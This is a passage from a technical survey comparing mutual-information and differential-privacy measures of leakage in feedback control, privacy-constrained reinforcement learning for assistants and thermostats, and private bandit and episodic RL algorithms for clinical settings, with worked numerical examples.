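In this last case, the commands already determine the states, so causally conditioned directed information is zero while mutual information is unbounded. A client who wants to hide its position from the operator needs to measure leakage with mutual information, because the operator knows the position exactly. Directed information suits a client who only wants to know what its own messages disclosed.

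Adding noise to the readings can also raise the mutual information. The table gives the formula's results for a plant that keeps its state until something moves it (A = 1) and a controller set to cancel the whole reading (k = −1), with no mask on the commands. Variances and errors are multiples of the process noise variance, and leaks are in nats per step.

| Noise variance on readings | Client to cloud | Cloud to client | Total MI | Variance of the state | Cloud's mean squared error |
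|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.05 | 1.29 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.885 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 101 | 9.5 |

Total MI is lowest when the noise variance is 0.885 and almost triples when the variance rises to 100. Pedram and colleagues conclude that noisier readings do not always mean more privacy. But the cloud's error grows with the noise across all four settings. When readings are very noisy, the cloud sends large mistaken commands that make the state swing widely, and the cloud knows roughly what those commands were. MI rises because there is much more to know about the state, even though the cloud estimates it less accurately. For a client who cares how precisely the operator can locate it, the error column is the better guide, and the client-to-cloud column ranks the four settings in the same order.

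### Observers who revise their guesses

In *Privacy-utility trade-off under continual observation*, Erdogdu and Fawaz also arrive at both MI and directed information, but they start from what the observer does with old guesses. A user has a private series S_1,…,S_T and releases Z_1,…,Z_T, a distorted version of some related data. At every step, the observer assigns probabilities to the possible values of the secret and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value.

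One observer goes back after each release and revises its guesses about all earlier secrets. The average reduction in its penalty is the MI between the two series. The other guesses each secret once, using the releases so far, and never revises. Erdogdu and Fawaz equate its gain with the directed information from the releases to the secrets:

I(Z^T → S^T) = Σ_t I(Z^t; S_t | S^{t−1}).

By contrast, the terms in Tanaka and colleagues' measure contain the whole history X^t, so the measure counts what a new reading reveals about the past.

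The match with the second observer also needs an assumption that is missing from the definition. The formula conditions on the earlier secrets, so the observer must learn each true value before guessing the next. In the case of the health app's diabetes question, an observer who learns the true answer after the first evening has nothing left to discover, so the formula gives 0.111 nats however long the study runs. An observer who never learns it but makes a fresh guess every evening gains a little more each time, for a total of more than 11 nats about a single bit over 30 evenings. The observer who revises old guesses gains 0.683 nats, which is the sensible figure.

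Erdogdu and Fawaz tested their method on electricity data from six houses. They distorted each home's total load to hide when the microwave was on while still letting a service provider detect the washer-dryer. They scored detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. At their strictest setting, the microwave score fell from 0.856 to 0.511, while the washer-dryer score fell only from 0.892 to 0.883. The attacker had trained only on undistorted data, so the drop may overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts to the distortion.

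When the secrets form a Markov chain and each data point depends only on the present and previous secrets, choosing the distortion step by step can work as well as planning it for the whole series. The proof assumes that the releases do not influence later secrets, whereas commands to a plant would.

### Differential privacy for trajectories

*Differentially Private Filtering* (Le Ny and Pappas, 2012) extends DP from databases to systems that process signals over time. Two inputs are neighbours, or adjacent, if they differ only in one participant's trajectory and the distance between the two versions is at most a chosen bound. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all steps. With a bound of 1, neighbours may differ by 1 at a single step or by 0.1 at each of 100 steps. Because the bound covers the whole trajectory, the noise needed at each step does not grow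 with time. Covering the whole trajectory also makes the guarantee stronger than one for a single step, but it does not protect everything a person contributes.

The sensitivity of a system is the largest distance between its outputs for two neighbouring inputs. For a linear filter, it is the adjacency bound multiplied by the most that the filter can amplify a signal of any frequency. The system satisfies (ε,δ)-DP if every output carries fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at least

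σ = sensitivity · (K + √(K² + 2ε)) / (2ε),

where K is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability δ. For sensitivity 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives 4.38. A simpler and widely used formula, √(2·ln(1.25/δ))/ε, gives 4.84, which is therefore enough.

A system can add noise to each participant's signal or to the final output. Le Ny and Pappas compare these two options for a service that publishes the total of its users' signals, averaged over a recent window. With 1,000 users and a window of ten steps, adding noise to each user's signal produces 100 times the mean squared error of adding it to the output. But a client who does not trust the cloud has to add the noise before sending anything, as under local DP.

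*Privacy in Feedback* (2017) applied this approach to a cloud that sends commands back, and Yazdani, Jones and colleagues developed it further in *Differentially Private LQ Control* (2018). They argue that feedback does not harm privacy, because each command is computed from readings that already contain noise, and post-processing cannot weaken DP. This argument skips a step, since the next reading comes from a state that earlier commands have already changed.

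Their conclusion still holds for a linear plant. A given sequence of noisy readings determines the commands, apart from any randomness the cloud adds, and the same commands shift both neighbouring trajectories equally. The distance between the trajectories is therefore the same as it would be without commands, which answers the worry that neighbouring histories may drift apart once a system acts on them. In a nonlinear plant, one command can move two states by different amounts, so the argument fails.

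The plant's memory can still push two histories farther apart than the adjacency bound allows. Suppose they differ in one disturbance of size 1, such as an opened window. If 90% of any deviation survives each step, the differences are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which gives a Euclidean distance of about 2.3. Noise of 4.84 then gives ε of about 2.1 instead of 1. If the whole deviation persists, the distance reaches 10 after 100 steps, and ε is about 11. A client who wants to hide an event has to set the bound by the event's later effects as well as its initial size.

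### What the noise costs

Yazdani and colleagues also calculate the control cost. The privacy noise leaves the controller's gains unchanged but makes the cloud's estimate of the state worse. For a one-dimensional plant with A = B = 1, process noise of variance 1, and weights of 1 on the squared state and squared command, the average cost per step is 1.62 without privacy noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4.84 to each reading raises the cost to 5.99, and the increase equals the cloud's mean squared error in estimating the state. The directed information is then 0.10 nats per step. Tightening ε to 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 43 and raises the cost to about 44.

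In a simulation of 100 vehicles, Yazdani and colleagues set ε to ln 3, or about 1.10, and δ to 0.001, which requires noise of 2.96 on each position and velocity. The vehicles stayed close to their targets. The extra control cost fell quickly as ε rose to 0.5 and slowly after that. A separate calculation used δ = 0.05, which is large enough to make the protection weak at any ε. In that calculation, the smallest error an eavesdropper could achieve, summed over position and velocity, fell from 38.8 at ε = 0.1 to 2.95 at ε = 1.

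Most of these designs use Gaussian noise because standard controllers handle it easily, a reason that *Differential Privacy on Affine Manifolds* (2026) also gives. However, Gaussian noise requires a positive δ. Jang, Teranishi and Kim (2026) point out another drawback in *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems*. The cloud must know the exact noise distribution to compute the best commands, and the client may prefer not to disclose it. Their controller needs only a range of possible Gaussian and Laplace distributions, and guards against the worst distribution in a larger set that contains them all. Using the larger set makes the problem solvable but the control more cautious than necessary.

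### A model or a bound

Differential privacy and mutual information require different assumptions about the state. Suppose a client sends one reading of a one-dimensional state with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4.84. If neighbouring states differ by at most 1, the release satisfies DP with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the state is Gaussian with variance v, the mutual information between the state and the release is ½·ln(1 + v/4.84²) nats.

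| Variance of the state | MI in nats | Cloud's uncertainty before (standard deviation) | Cloud's uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 10 | 4.4 |

The DP guarantee is the same in both rows. In the second row, the cloud still cannot reliably distinguish a state of 3 from a state of 4. But it can often tell whether the state is near 10 or near −10, because states 20 apart are not neighbours and ε for such a pair is about 26. Raising the adjacency bound to 10 would require noise of 48.4 and bring the leak back to 0.021 nats. Choosing a bound that protects what the client cares about therefore requires some knowledge of how widely the state varies, even though the definition of DP uses no prior.

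Liu, Kawano and Cao (2025), in *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information*, criticise DP for ignoring what an observer already knows, such as the normal temperature range of a building, and MI for hiding rare but severe leaks in an average. They instead use pointwise maximal leakage, which measures the largest factor by which the observed output raises the probability density of any state. For the single Gaussian release, the logarithm of that factor is the MI plus z²/2, where z is the number of standard deviations between the released value and its mean.

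This catches unusual releases, but it is also affected by states that hardly ever occur. With a variance of 1, a released value one standard deviation above its mean has a leakage of 0.52 nats. The state whose density rises by that factor is almost five standard deviations from normal, and it remains extremely unlikely after the release.

An MI guarantee depends more directly on the model. Suppose a client with the plant from the masks table believes that the process noise has variance 1, and sets the noise on its readings to the optimal 0.885. It expects to leak 0.83 nats per step, but if the true variance is only 0.01, it leaks 2.30. Pedram and colleagues recommend masking the commands to protect against such errors, and their formula supports this. With a command mask of variance 1 and the reading noise raised to 1.77 to match, the leak under the same error is only 0.88 nats. However,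 under the assumed model, the two masks together double the state's variance.

The model must also be simple enough to calculate with. *Optimal Privacy-Aware Co-Design of Quantizer and Controller in Networked Control Systems* (2026) notes that most work on privacy in closed-loop control covers only linear systems with Gaussian noise. Outside that setting, MI generally has no exact formula.

Tanaka and colleagues concede that needing a precise model is a weakness compared with DP, but add that control engineers often know something about the plant and should use that knowledge. Le Ny and Pappas had already argued that an information-theoretic guarantee also requires a model of everything else the observer might know, including facts that come to light only after the release. Under DP, a model of the plant is still useful for estimating the state from noisy readings, but an error in it makes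 the control worse without weakening the privacy guarantee. This is a strong reason to use DP to set the noise when the model is doubtful. The client still has to choose the adjacency bound, and calculating the directed information under its best model is a useful check on whether the bound is too small.

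## A virtual assistant whose actions are public

Other people can see a virtual assistant's actions, such as booking appointments or opening websites. The client of a cloud controller can add noise to its readings before sending them, but an assistant leaks information through its actions, so it has to change them to leak less. Cundy and Ermon trained such an assistant under a limit on mutual information (MI) and compared it with one trained under differential privacy (DP).

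### Four mirrors and a VPN

The assistant's owner has one of four network addresses, all equally likely. At each of ten steps, the assistant either connects to a website through one of four mirrors, which are copies of the site on different servers, or buys a VPN, a service that reroutes its traffic. The mirror that matches the owner's address is the quickest and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0.5. Buying the VPN earns nothing in that step, but every mirror earns 0.9 afterward. The observer sees the assistant's actions and tries to infer the address.

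If privacy doesn't matter, the assistant should always use the matching mirror. It then earns 10 over the ten steps, but any one action reveals the address completely, a leak of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. It can reveal nothing by using the same mirror whatever the address, which earns 6.25 on average. Buying the VPN at the first step and then using any fixed mirror also reveals nothing, and earns 8.1. With three steps or fewer, buying the VPN would earn less than using a fixed mirror from the start.

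Cundy and Ermon state the problem as

maximise E[Σ_t r_t] subject to I(a_t; u_t) ≤ c_t at every step t,

where r_t is the reward, a_t is the action, u_t is the sensitive part of the state (here the address) and c_t is the limit. The trained policy found exactly the VPN plan. Its average MI per step was 0.0047 nats, against 1.38 for a policy trained without the constraint.

### Training with a penalty on leakage

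In training, Cundy and Ermon replace the limit with a penalty by subtracting a multiple of I(a_t; u_t) from the reward. Policy-gradient methods run the policy many times and shift its probabilities towards actions that led to more reward. Leakage is harder to handle than an ordinary reward because whether an action reveals the address depends on what the assistant would have done for other owners.

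They therefore train a second model, the discriminator, to predict the secret from the action. The quantity ln[p(u_t|a_t)/p(u_t)] measures how far one action moved the prediction towards the true secret, and its average is the estimate of MI. (With only four addresses, they could skip the discriminator and count how often each action went with each address.)

The gradient has two parts. The first makes actions that reveal the secret less likely. The second adjusts the probability of earlier actions according to how much they contributed to reaching states in which the assistant later revealed the secret, so training can favour a purchase that reduces leakage only at later steps. The second part requires a model of how actions change the state. The 2024 version of the paper, which Cundy and Ermon published with Rishi Desai, adds a more direct estimator for systems with differentiable dynamics.

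### Hiding the secret from the policy

A simpler idea is to train an ordinary policy that never receives the address. This would work perfectly in the mirror example. The only other part of the state is whether the assistant has a VPN, which carries no information about the address, so the assistant's best plan would be to buy the VPN and use any mirror. The experiment therefore shows that the training method can find a good plan, but not that the problem needed an MI constraint.

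Removing the secret from the policy's input fails when the ordinary state is correlated with the secret, as in another of Cundy and Ermon's examples. A delivery firm moves its service centre one unit up or down at each step to stay near a customer. A secret bit determines whether the customer starts around position 0 or position 2, and has no effect after that. The best policy needs only the positions of the centre and the customer, so removing the bit from its input changes nothing. The centre's first move still tends to reveal the bit, because the centre moves towards the customer.

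The same thing happens in a simulation of US food aid based on 5,304 survey records from Washington, D.C. The policy decides each year whether to help a household, and the secret is the household's race. The unconstrained policy helped every household below the poverty line and none above it. That rule uses only income, but income is correlated with race, so the decisions also reveal something about race. The constrained policy randomised some decisions, which removed the measured leak without changing the final distribution of incomes much.

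For a single decision, zero mutual information means that both groups receive aid at the same rate, even if one group is poorer. Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. It hides race from someone who sees only the decisions, but it can also direct aid away from people who need it.

### Protecting the rewards or the address

For the comparison with DP, Cundy and Ermon used a private form of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) aims to stop anyone who examines the trained estimates from working out the rewards behind them, because the rewards may reflect users' preferences.

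Wang and Hegde treat two reward functions as neighbours if the rewards never differ by more than 1. Every reward can change at once, so the usual approach of hiding one data point among many does not help, and they add a random curve, drawn from a Gaussian process, to the whole set of estimates during training. The guarantee covers the estimates for any number of states, whereas an earlier method protected them only for a fixed set. In a small test at ε = 0.45, their method did much better than two alternatives that add noise to the rewards or to the training gradients, neither of which improved during training.

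Cundy and Ermon ran this method on the mirror problem with ε = 0.05 and several noise levels. More noise made the assistant's actions more random and reduced the leakage. At the highest noise level, the assistant still leaked 0.11 nats and its reward was 7.5, while their own policy leaked 0.004 nats with a reward of 8.10. They conclude that the existing DP formulation is not well suited to hiding a sensitive state.

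That is true of this formulation, but it protects the reward function rather than the address. Suppose an assistant ignores its rewards and uses a table, fixed before training, that assigns a different mirror to each address. Its estimates are the same for every reward function, so they satisfy Wang and Hegde's definition with ε = 0. Anyone who knows the table can nevertheless read the address from a single action.

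A fairer comparison applies DP to the mapping from address to actions. Any two addresses are neighbours, and the output is the whole sequence of actions. Neighbouring histories, which are hard to define in a system with feedback, are not needed here because the address stays fixed and the definition compares whole episodes. One way to satisfy this definition is randomised response with four answers. At ε = 1, the assistant picks the matching mirror with probability e/(e + 3), or 0.475, and each of the others with probability 0.175. It can draw one mirror at the start and keep it, or draw a new one at every step. The table compares these options with the earlier policies and gives MI in nats.

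| Policy | MI from one action | MI from all ten actions | ε for the whole episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching mirror | 1.39 | 1.39 | none | 10 |
| New random mirror at each step | 0.118 | 0.80 | 10 | 7.4 |
| One random mirror, kept throughout | 0.118 | 0.118 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Same mirror for every owner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| VPN, then the same mirror | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Randomising a single connection gives nearly the same leak and reward as the noisiest version of private Q-learning, so the large gap in the experiment comes from adding noise where a better solution exists. The VPN plan satisfies DP with ε = 0, the strictest guarantee. A designer who limited ε for the whole episode would choose this plan for any limit below about 1.59, above which randomising earns more. Cundy and Ermon credit their method with taking account of feedback where private Q-learning only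 adds noise, but a designer who required DP for the address would also benefit from planning ahead.

Averaging makes a smaller difference than the VPN, which raised the average reward from 6.25 to 8.1. With a limit of 0.118 nats on the whole episode, the assistant could skip the VPN with probability 0.085 and use the matching mirror throughout, and otherwise follow the VPN plan. This raises the average reward to about 8.26, but it completely exposes about one owner in twelve, so δ would have to be at least 0.085 for any finite ε.

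### One action or all ten

Drawing a new mirror at each step and keeping the first one look identical to an observer who sees a single action. An observer who sees all ten learns almost seven times as much from the first policy. In symbols, Cundy and Ermon's ordering of the four possible observers is

I(a_t; u_t) ≤ I(τ_a; u_t) ≤ I(τ_a; τ_u) ≤ I(τ_a, τ_x; τ_u).

Here τ_a, τ_u and τ_x are the full sequences of actions, sensitive states and ordinary states. In the mirror example, the last three are equal, because the address never changes and the actions show whether the assistant has a VPN. The constraint used in training covers only the first, so it does not distinguish the two random policies.

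A per-step constraint can miss the entire leak. Suppose the assistant picks its first mirror at random from the four, then picks its second by moving along zero, one, two or three places depending on the address. Each mirror on its own is equally likely to be any of the four, so both steps satisfy a limit of zero, but together they reveal the address. The first mirror is the key and the second is the scrambled secret, as in Cuff and Yu's example. A policy that depends only on the current state can do this if the state records the last mirror used.

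Cundy and Ermon's limit does not depend on what the observer remembers, unlike the terms of the chain rule. *Interaction-Aware Parameter Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Coupled Systems* (2025) uses the chain rule for a system that shares data with another while trying to hide one of its own parameters. The recipient in that paper remembers its own states as well as the earlier data.

Memory can also help the assistant. Keeping the first random mirror requires remembering it, but Cundy and Ermon consider only policies that depend on the current state. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures how uncertain an observer remains about a secret state after seeing a whole trajectory. In one of its examples, a policy with finite memory leaves the observer more uncertain than a policy without memory. The measure is harder to optimise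 because it is not a sum of rewards for each step.

Leakage can also shift to a step that isn't penalised. When Cundy and Ermon penalised only the delivery firm's first move, the centre moved the same way for both groups of customers, even when this reduced the reward. The next move then revealed a lot about the secret bit.

The strongest observer, who also sees the customer's position, learns about the bit from where the customer starts, and the firm cannot change that. If a policy doesn't use the bit, its moves add no information for this observer, so the total leakage is the same for every such policy. Cundy and Ermon prove that in problems of this type, a limit on this total never rules out the policy that earns the most. Training on the total, instead of the smaller amount that the actions alone reveal, needs no model of the dynamics, but it may have no effect on what the actions reveal.

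### When the estimate of leakage is too low

They tested this version on a variant in which the secret also makes one group of customers drift over time. The reported leak fell from about 0.45 to 0.35. Both figures must be too low, because this observer sees the first position, and with the starting positions they describe, that alone carries at least 0.50 nats about the bit. The discriminator is the likely cause. If the prior is known, an imperfect predictor underestimates the true MI on average, because the estimate measures only what that predictor learned, and an ideal observer would learn more.

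Their continuous-control experiment shows the problem. Random forces push a particle around a plane, and the policy applies a unit of force in one of four directions to keep it near the origin. The secret is the particle's position along one axis. The constrained policy let the particle drift much further along that axis and earned less reward. It had no action like the assistant's VPN purchase that would make the secret irrelevant.

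The discriminator in this experiment assumed that the position has a Gaussian distribution for any given action. It estimated that training cut the leakage to zero. A kernel density estimate, which does not assume a particular shape, showed MI rising again at later steps as the distribution became less Gaussian. The policy had reduced the leakage that the discriminator could detect. Cundy and Ermon suggest a more flexible discriminator, which should narrow the gap. However, a low estimate from a learned model would not bound what a better observer could infer. The same weakness affects the neural estimators of MI used for larger systems.

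DP avoids this estimation problem when the designer can calculate the probability of each action, as with the random mirrors. Its guarantee then follows from those probabilities and does not depend on how good an attacker the designer trained.

### A thermostat and a virtual classroom

*adaPARL* adapts the MI penalty to systems that learn one person's habits. If the penalty applies from the start, it can stop the system from learning what the person wants. The algorithm therefore fits a curve to MI as it rises during training and estimates its maximum. It sets a threshold at a chosen percentage of that maximum and penalises leakage only above the threshold. A weight ζ determines how much the penalty counts relative to the person's comfort or performance.

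In the first test, a thermostat chooses a temperature for three simulated residents based on whether they are asleep, relaxing, doing housework or out. The observer sees only the chosen temperatures. Without protection, the average MI was 1.45 bits, and the maximum for four activities is 2 bits. For a resident with moderately regular habits, an attacker who sorted the temperatures into four clusters matched the true activity 86% of the time.

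Replacing half of the temperatures with random ones cut this accuracy to 65%, and the adaptive penalty cut it to 50% with the threshold at 80% of the maximum and ζ at 0.6. Average mutual information was about 1 bit in both cases. The paper measures comfort by how much the predicted sensation of heat or cold varied. On this measure, the adaptive penalty did 57% better than a penalty applied from the start. The paper reports its gain over randomising as 43% in the abstract and 46% in the results.

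The two methods rank in the opposite order under DP. To keep learning, the thermostat tries a random temperature at least one time in ten, so every temperature has some chance of appearing. If there are 21 whole-degree settings, this alone gives an ε of up to 5.2 for a single action once the learned preferences are fixed. Adding the extra randomisation lowers ε to 2.9. Neither value gives strong protection for a device that can act every six minutes. The adaptive penalty gives more comfort for a similar average leak, but a single setting can be much stronger evidence of what the resident is doing.

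In the second test, 15 people watched lectures while wearing brain-activity sensors. The system inferred how alert, tired or dizzy they were, and could offer a break, switch between a flat screen and virtual reality, or change the content. With the adaptive penalty, the attacker identified the person's state 44% of the time on average, and quiz performance fell by 15%. With random actions, the attacker still identified the state 80% of the time when performance fell by 20%.

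The personal thresholds ranged from 0.89 to 1.16 bits. Each is 85% of that person's estimated maximum, so the limit is looser for people whose mental states the assistant's actions reveal more clearly. The attacker's accuracy fell as the threshold rose across the 15 participants, from 49% for the person with the lowest threshold to 36% for the person with the highest. Clustering is a weak attack that doesn't use the policy, so its low accuracy for people with high thresholds is poor evidence that their mental states were well hidden.

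## A learning system that treats one patient after another

A clinic's learning system can leak information about a patient through other people's treatments, whereas a thermostat that learns one resident's habits can expose only that resident. A patient's own treatment may reveal her condition, and so may the treatments the system later gives to others, because it uses earlier results to choose them.

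William Thompson introduced the simplest model of such a system, the multi-armed bandit, in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. The system gives each patient one of several treatments and observes a reward, such as 1 if she recovers and 0 if not. In a contextual bandit, the system also observes the patient's condition before choosing a treatment. In episodic reinforcement learning, the system treats each patient over an episode of H steps, and her state can change after every treatment. Regret is the total reward the system loses compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of patients, the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

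### One outcome or one patient

The narrowest unit to protect is one reward, such as whether one patient recovered. Neighbouring inputs are then two lists of outcomes that differ in one place. The blog post *Differential privacy for bandits and RL* objects that a patient may also want to hide that she took part at all, or how she would have responded to other treatments. It also objects that changing one outcome changes the treatments that follow, and therefore the later outcomes, so the two lists would not normally differ in only one place.

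The post solves this by making the whole patient the unit, described by the outcome she would have under every possible treatment. Replacing one patient then leaves the others unchanged. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) extends this to episodes by describing a patient as a tree that gives her response to every possible sequence of treatments. With two treatments and 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and the system observes only one of them. Neighbouring inputs differ in only one tree, although the histories they produce may diverge. This defines neighbours when actions change later states, at least when each episode belongs to a different person.

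If a patient returns for a second episode, she contributes two units, and the group rule gives her a guarantee of 2ε.

### Three observers

*Privacy-Utility Trade-offs in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Azize, 2024) considers a researcher who publicly releases the sequence of medicines given in a trial. In an ordinary clinic, the observers might instead be other patients, who each know their own treatment and may share that information with each other. A patient may also distrust the learning system itself. Each type of observer leads to a different form of differential privacy (DP).

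Let U = (u_1,…,u_K) be the K patients, and let U′ be the same list with patient k replaced. M(U) is everything the system outputs, and M_−k(U) is that output without patient k's treatments.

Central DP protects patient k from the public. It is the ordinary (ε,δ)-DP inequality applied to M(U), with U and U′ as neighbours.

Joint DP protects her from all the other patients together, by applying the inequality only to M_−k(U):

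Pr[M_−k(U) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M_−k(U′) ∈ E] + δ.

Local differential privacy (DP) protects a patient from the learning system. She, or a device she trusts, randomises her record before sending it, and any two possible records count as neighbours.

Joint DP has two versions. Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, cover only what later patients receive, while Vietri and colleagues also cover what earlier patients received. A patient's data cannot affect earlier treatments, but the difference still matters because earlier and later patients can combine what they received. Suppose the system tells each patient how many people so far have tested positive, and adds the same random number to every total. Later patients alone cannot learn much about patient k, because the unknown number shifts all their totals equally. But if the patients just before and just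 after patient k subtract one total from the other, the random number cancels. The patient after k can then subtract her own result to get patient k's.

### Where central DP works

Central DP worsens the system's decisions only slightly when the same treatment is best for everybody. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%. The system does not know this, so it has to keep giving B to a few patients in case B is better. Without privacy, each patient given B provides about 0.0204 nats of evidence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a 50% and a 60% cure rate.

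Azize and Debabrota Basu bound how much of this evidence can appear in the published treatments when the policy satisfies ε-DP. They imagine the same patients under both cure rates and match the outcomes as closely as possible. The outcomes then differ for 10% of the patients who receive B, and each difference changes the log-probability of any published sequence by at most ε. The limit is therefore 0.1ε nats per patient who receives B, which is tighter than 0.0204 nats if ε is below about 0.2.

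With K patients in total, the number who receive B must eventually grow at least as fast as 49·ln K when ε = 1, which is the same lower bound as without privacy. The bound rises to 100·ln K at ε = 0.1 and 1,000·ln K at ε = 0.01.

The algorithm AdaP-UCB comes within a constant factor of this limit. It gives one treatment repeatedly until the number of patients who have received it doubles. It then averages the outcomes of only those new patients and adds Laplace noise. Each patient's outcome enters only one noisy average, so her privacy loss does not grow with the length of the trial.

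### Why central DP fails for personal treatment

Suppose instead that there are two equally common conditions, and each needs a different treatment. Let p₁ be the probability that a patient with condition 1 receives treatment 1, and p₂ the probability that a patient with condition 2 receives treatment 2, given everything that happened before. Under central DP with δ = 0, an observer of the treatment must not be able to tell the conditions apart too well, so

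p₁ ≤ e^ε · (1 − p₂) and p₂ ≤ e^ε · (1 − p₁).

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(p₁ + p₂)/2 ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, patients therefore receive the right treatment at most 73.1% of the time. The system can do no better than apply randomised response to the patient's condition. Learning does not raise this limit, which applies even to a system that knows from the start which treatment suits which condition. If the wrong treatment lowers the chance of recovery from 80% to 40%, a clinic with 10,000 patients will, on average, treat at least 2,689 of them wrongly and have about 1,080 fewer recoveries than if it treated everyone correctly. These losses grow in proportion to the number of patients.

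Shariff and Sheffet proved that regret must grow linearly in this way whenever ε is below ln 2 and δ is below 0.25. For δ = 0, the inequalities above extend the result to every finite ε, although the loss may be small. At ε = 5, the system needs to treat only one patient in 149 wrongly, but each treatment may multiply an observer's odds about the patient's condition by as much as 148.

Limiting mutual information (MI) also limits how accurate treatment can be. If a treatment is right with probability r and the two conditions are equally likely, the treatment must carry at least ln 2 − h(r) nats of information about the condition, where h(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. This minimum is 0.111 nats for r = 0.731, 0.495 for r = 0.95, and the full ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for perfect treatment. A limit of 0.1 nats would cap the system's accuracy at about 72%.

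The measures again give different results for a rare condition. If one patient in 100 has it, treating everyone correctly leaks 0.056 nats on average, which is within the limit of 0.1, but central DP at ε = 1 does not allow this. Under that constraint, if 1% of the patients without the condition receive the treatment for it, at most 2.7% of the patients with the condition can receive it.

### How joint DP gets around the problem

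Joint DP lets each patient's treatment depend on her condition as strongly as necessary, because her treatment is no longer part of the output. The system only has to limit what other patients' treatments reveal about her data.

The usual way to prove joint DP is with the billboard lemma. Suppose the clinic posts its current policy on a public billboard, and each patient looks up the treatment for her own condition. If the clinic computes the posted policies with ordinary DP, the treatments satisfy joint DP, because each patient's treatment depends only on the billboard and her own data.

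*Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) uses this idea in its Private-UCB-VI algorithm. Suppose there are S states, A treatments, H steps per patient and K patients. For each patient, the algorithm does the following.

1. It reads noisy counts of how often earlier patients received each treatment in each state at each step, what the total cost was, and which state came next. (Cost plays the role of negative reward.)
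2. It divides these counts to estimate the average cost of each treatment and the probability of each next state.
3. It plans backwards from the last step. The estimated cost of treatment a in state s at step h is

 Q_h(s,a) = c̃_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P̃_h(s′|s,a) · V_{h+1}(s′) − β_h(s,a),

 where c̃ and P̃ are the estimates from the previous step, V_{h+1}(s′) is the lowest estimated cost from the next state onwards, and β is a bonus for uncertainty.
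4. In each state, the patient receives the treatment with the lowest Q.
5. The algorithm adds her results to the counts.

The bonus makes rarely tried treatments look better than the data suggest, so researchers call this optimistic planning. Each time the system tries such a treatment, its count rises and its bonus shrinks, so the system stops choosing it if the results are poor. One part of the bonus allows for chance variation between patients and another allows for the privacy noise, so a private system explores more than a non-private one.

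The noisy counts come from tree aggregation, which builds running totals from noisy subtotals arranged in a binary tree over the patients. For example, the count after 13 patients is the sum of three subtotals, which cover patients 1 to 8, patients 9 to 12, and patient 13. With K patients, each patient's result enters about log₂ K subtotals, and each count is the sum of at most about log₂ K subtotals. A problem with six states, two treatments and 20 steps has 1,920 counters, but each patient adds to at most 60 of them, so the noise can depend on the number of steps, H, instead of the number of counters.

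Under local DP, the algorithm cannot use a tree in this way, because each patient has to add noise before anyone combines the results. The next table uses Chowdhury and Zhou's noise settings for 20 steps per patient and ε = 1.

| Patients | Typical error in a count, joint DP | Typical error in a count, local DP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3,200 | 12,000 |
| 200,000 | 4,400 | 38,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 5,800 | 120,000 |

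### What the noise costs in regret

With T = KH steps in total, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Chowdhury and Zhou prove these upper bounds on regret:

Joint DP: √(SAH³T) + S²AH³/ε

Local DP: √(SAH³T) + S²A√(H⁵T)/ε

The first term is the loss from learning, which occurs even without privacy. Under joint DP, the privacy term does not grow with T, so it eventually becomes negligible compared with the first term. Under local DP, it stays a fixed multiple of the first term as T grows. Vietri and colleagues had claimed the joint bound for an earlier algorithm, but Chowdhury and Zhou found that the proof treats the noisy estimates as if they were the true values. Vietri and colleagues also prove that joint DP must add at least about SAH/ε to the loss.

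With six states, two treatments, 20 steps and ε = 1, the joint privacy term is larger than the learning term until the system has treated about 170,000 patients. The local privacy term is always about 400 times the learning term.

Chowdhury and Zhou tested the algorithm on a problem of this size called RiverSwim, in which a swimmer must struggle upstream to reach the larger reward. Over 20,000 episodes, the performance loss from joint DP became negligible, while the loss from local DP stayed high. However, they tuned the size of the uncertainty bonus for the experiment. With the theoretical settings at ε = 1 and 95% confidence, the margin of error on each count would be about 24,000, more than the number of episodes. The experiment supports the predicted pattern, but the formal guarantee is almost uninformative for a clinic of that size.

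In linear contextual bandits, where a patient's expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, the regret added by joint DP may not shrink relative to the regret from learning. Shariff and Sheffet's bound contains a privacy term of about d^(3/4)·√(T/ε), which grows as fast as the learning term as the number of rounds T increases. Shariff and Sheffet also simulated five features and 25 actions at ε = 1, with a rather weak δ of 0.1. The regret of the private algorithms took about 20 million rounds to level off, while the regret of the non-private one was too small to see on the same chart.

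Azize and Basu avoid this difficulty by assuming that the patients' features are public and only their outcomes are private. In 2024 they posed an open problem: how much does joint DP worsen performance when the features are private? *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives procedures whose rates do not depend on the number of features.

### Results from 2026

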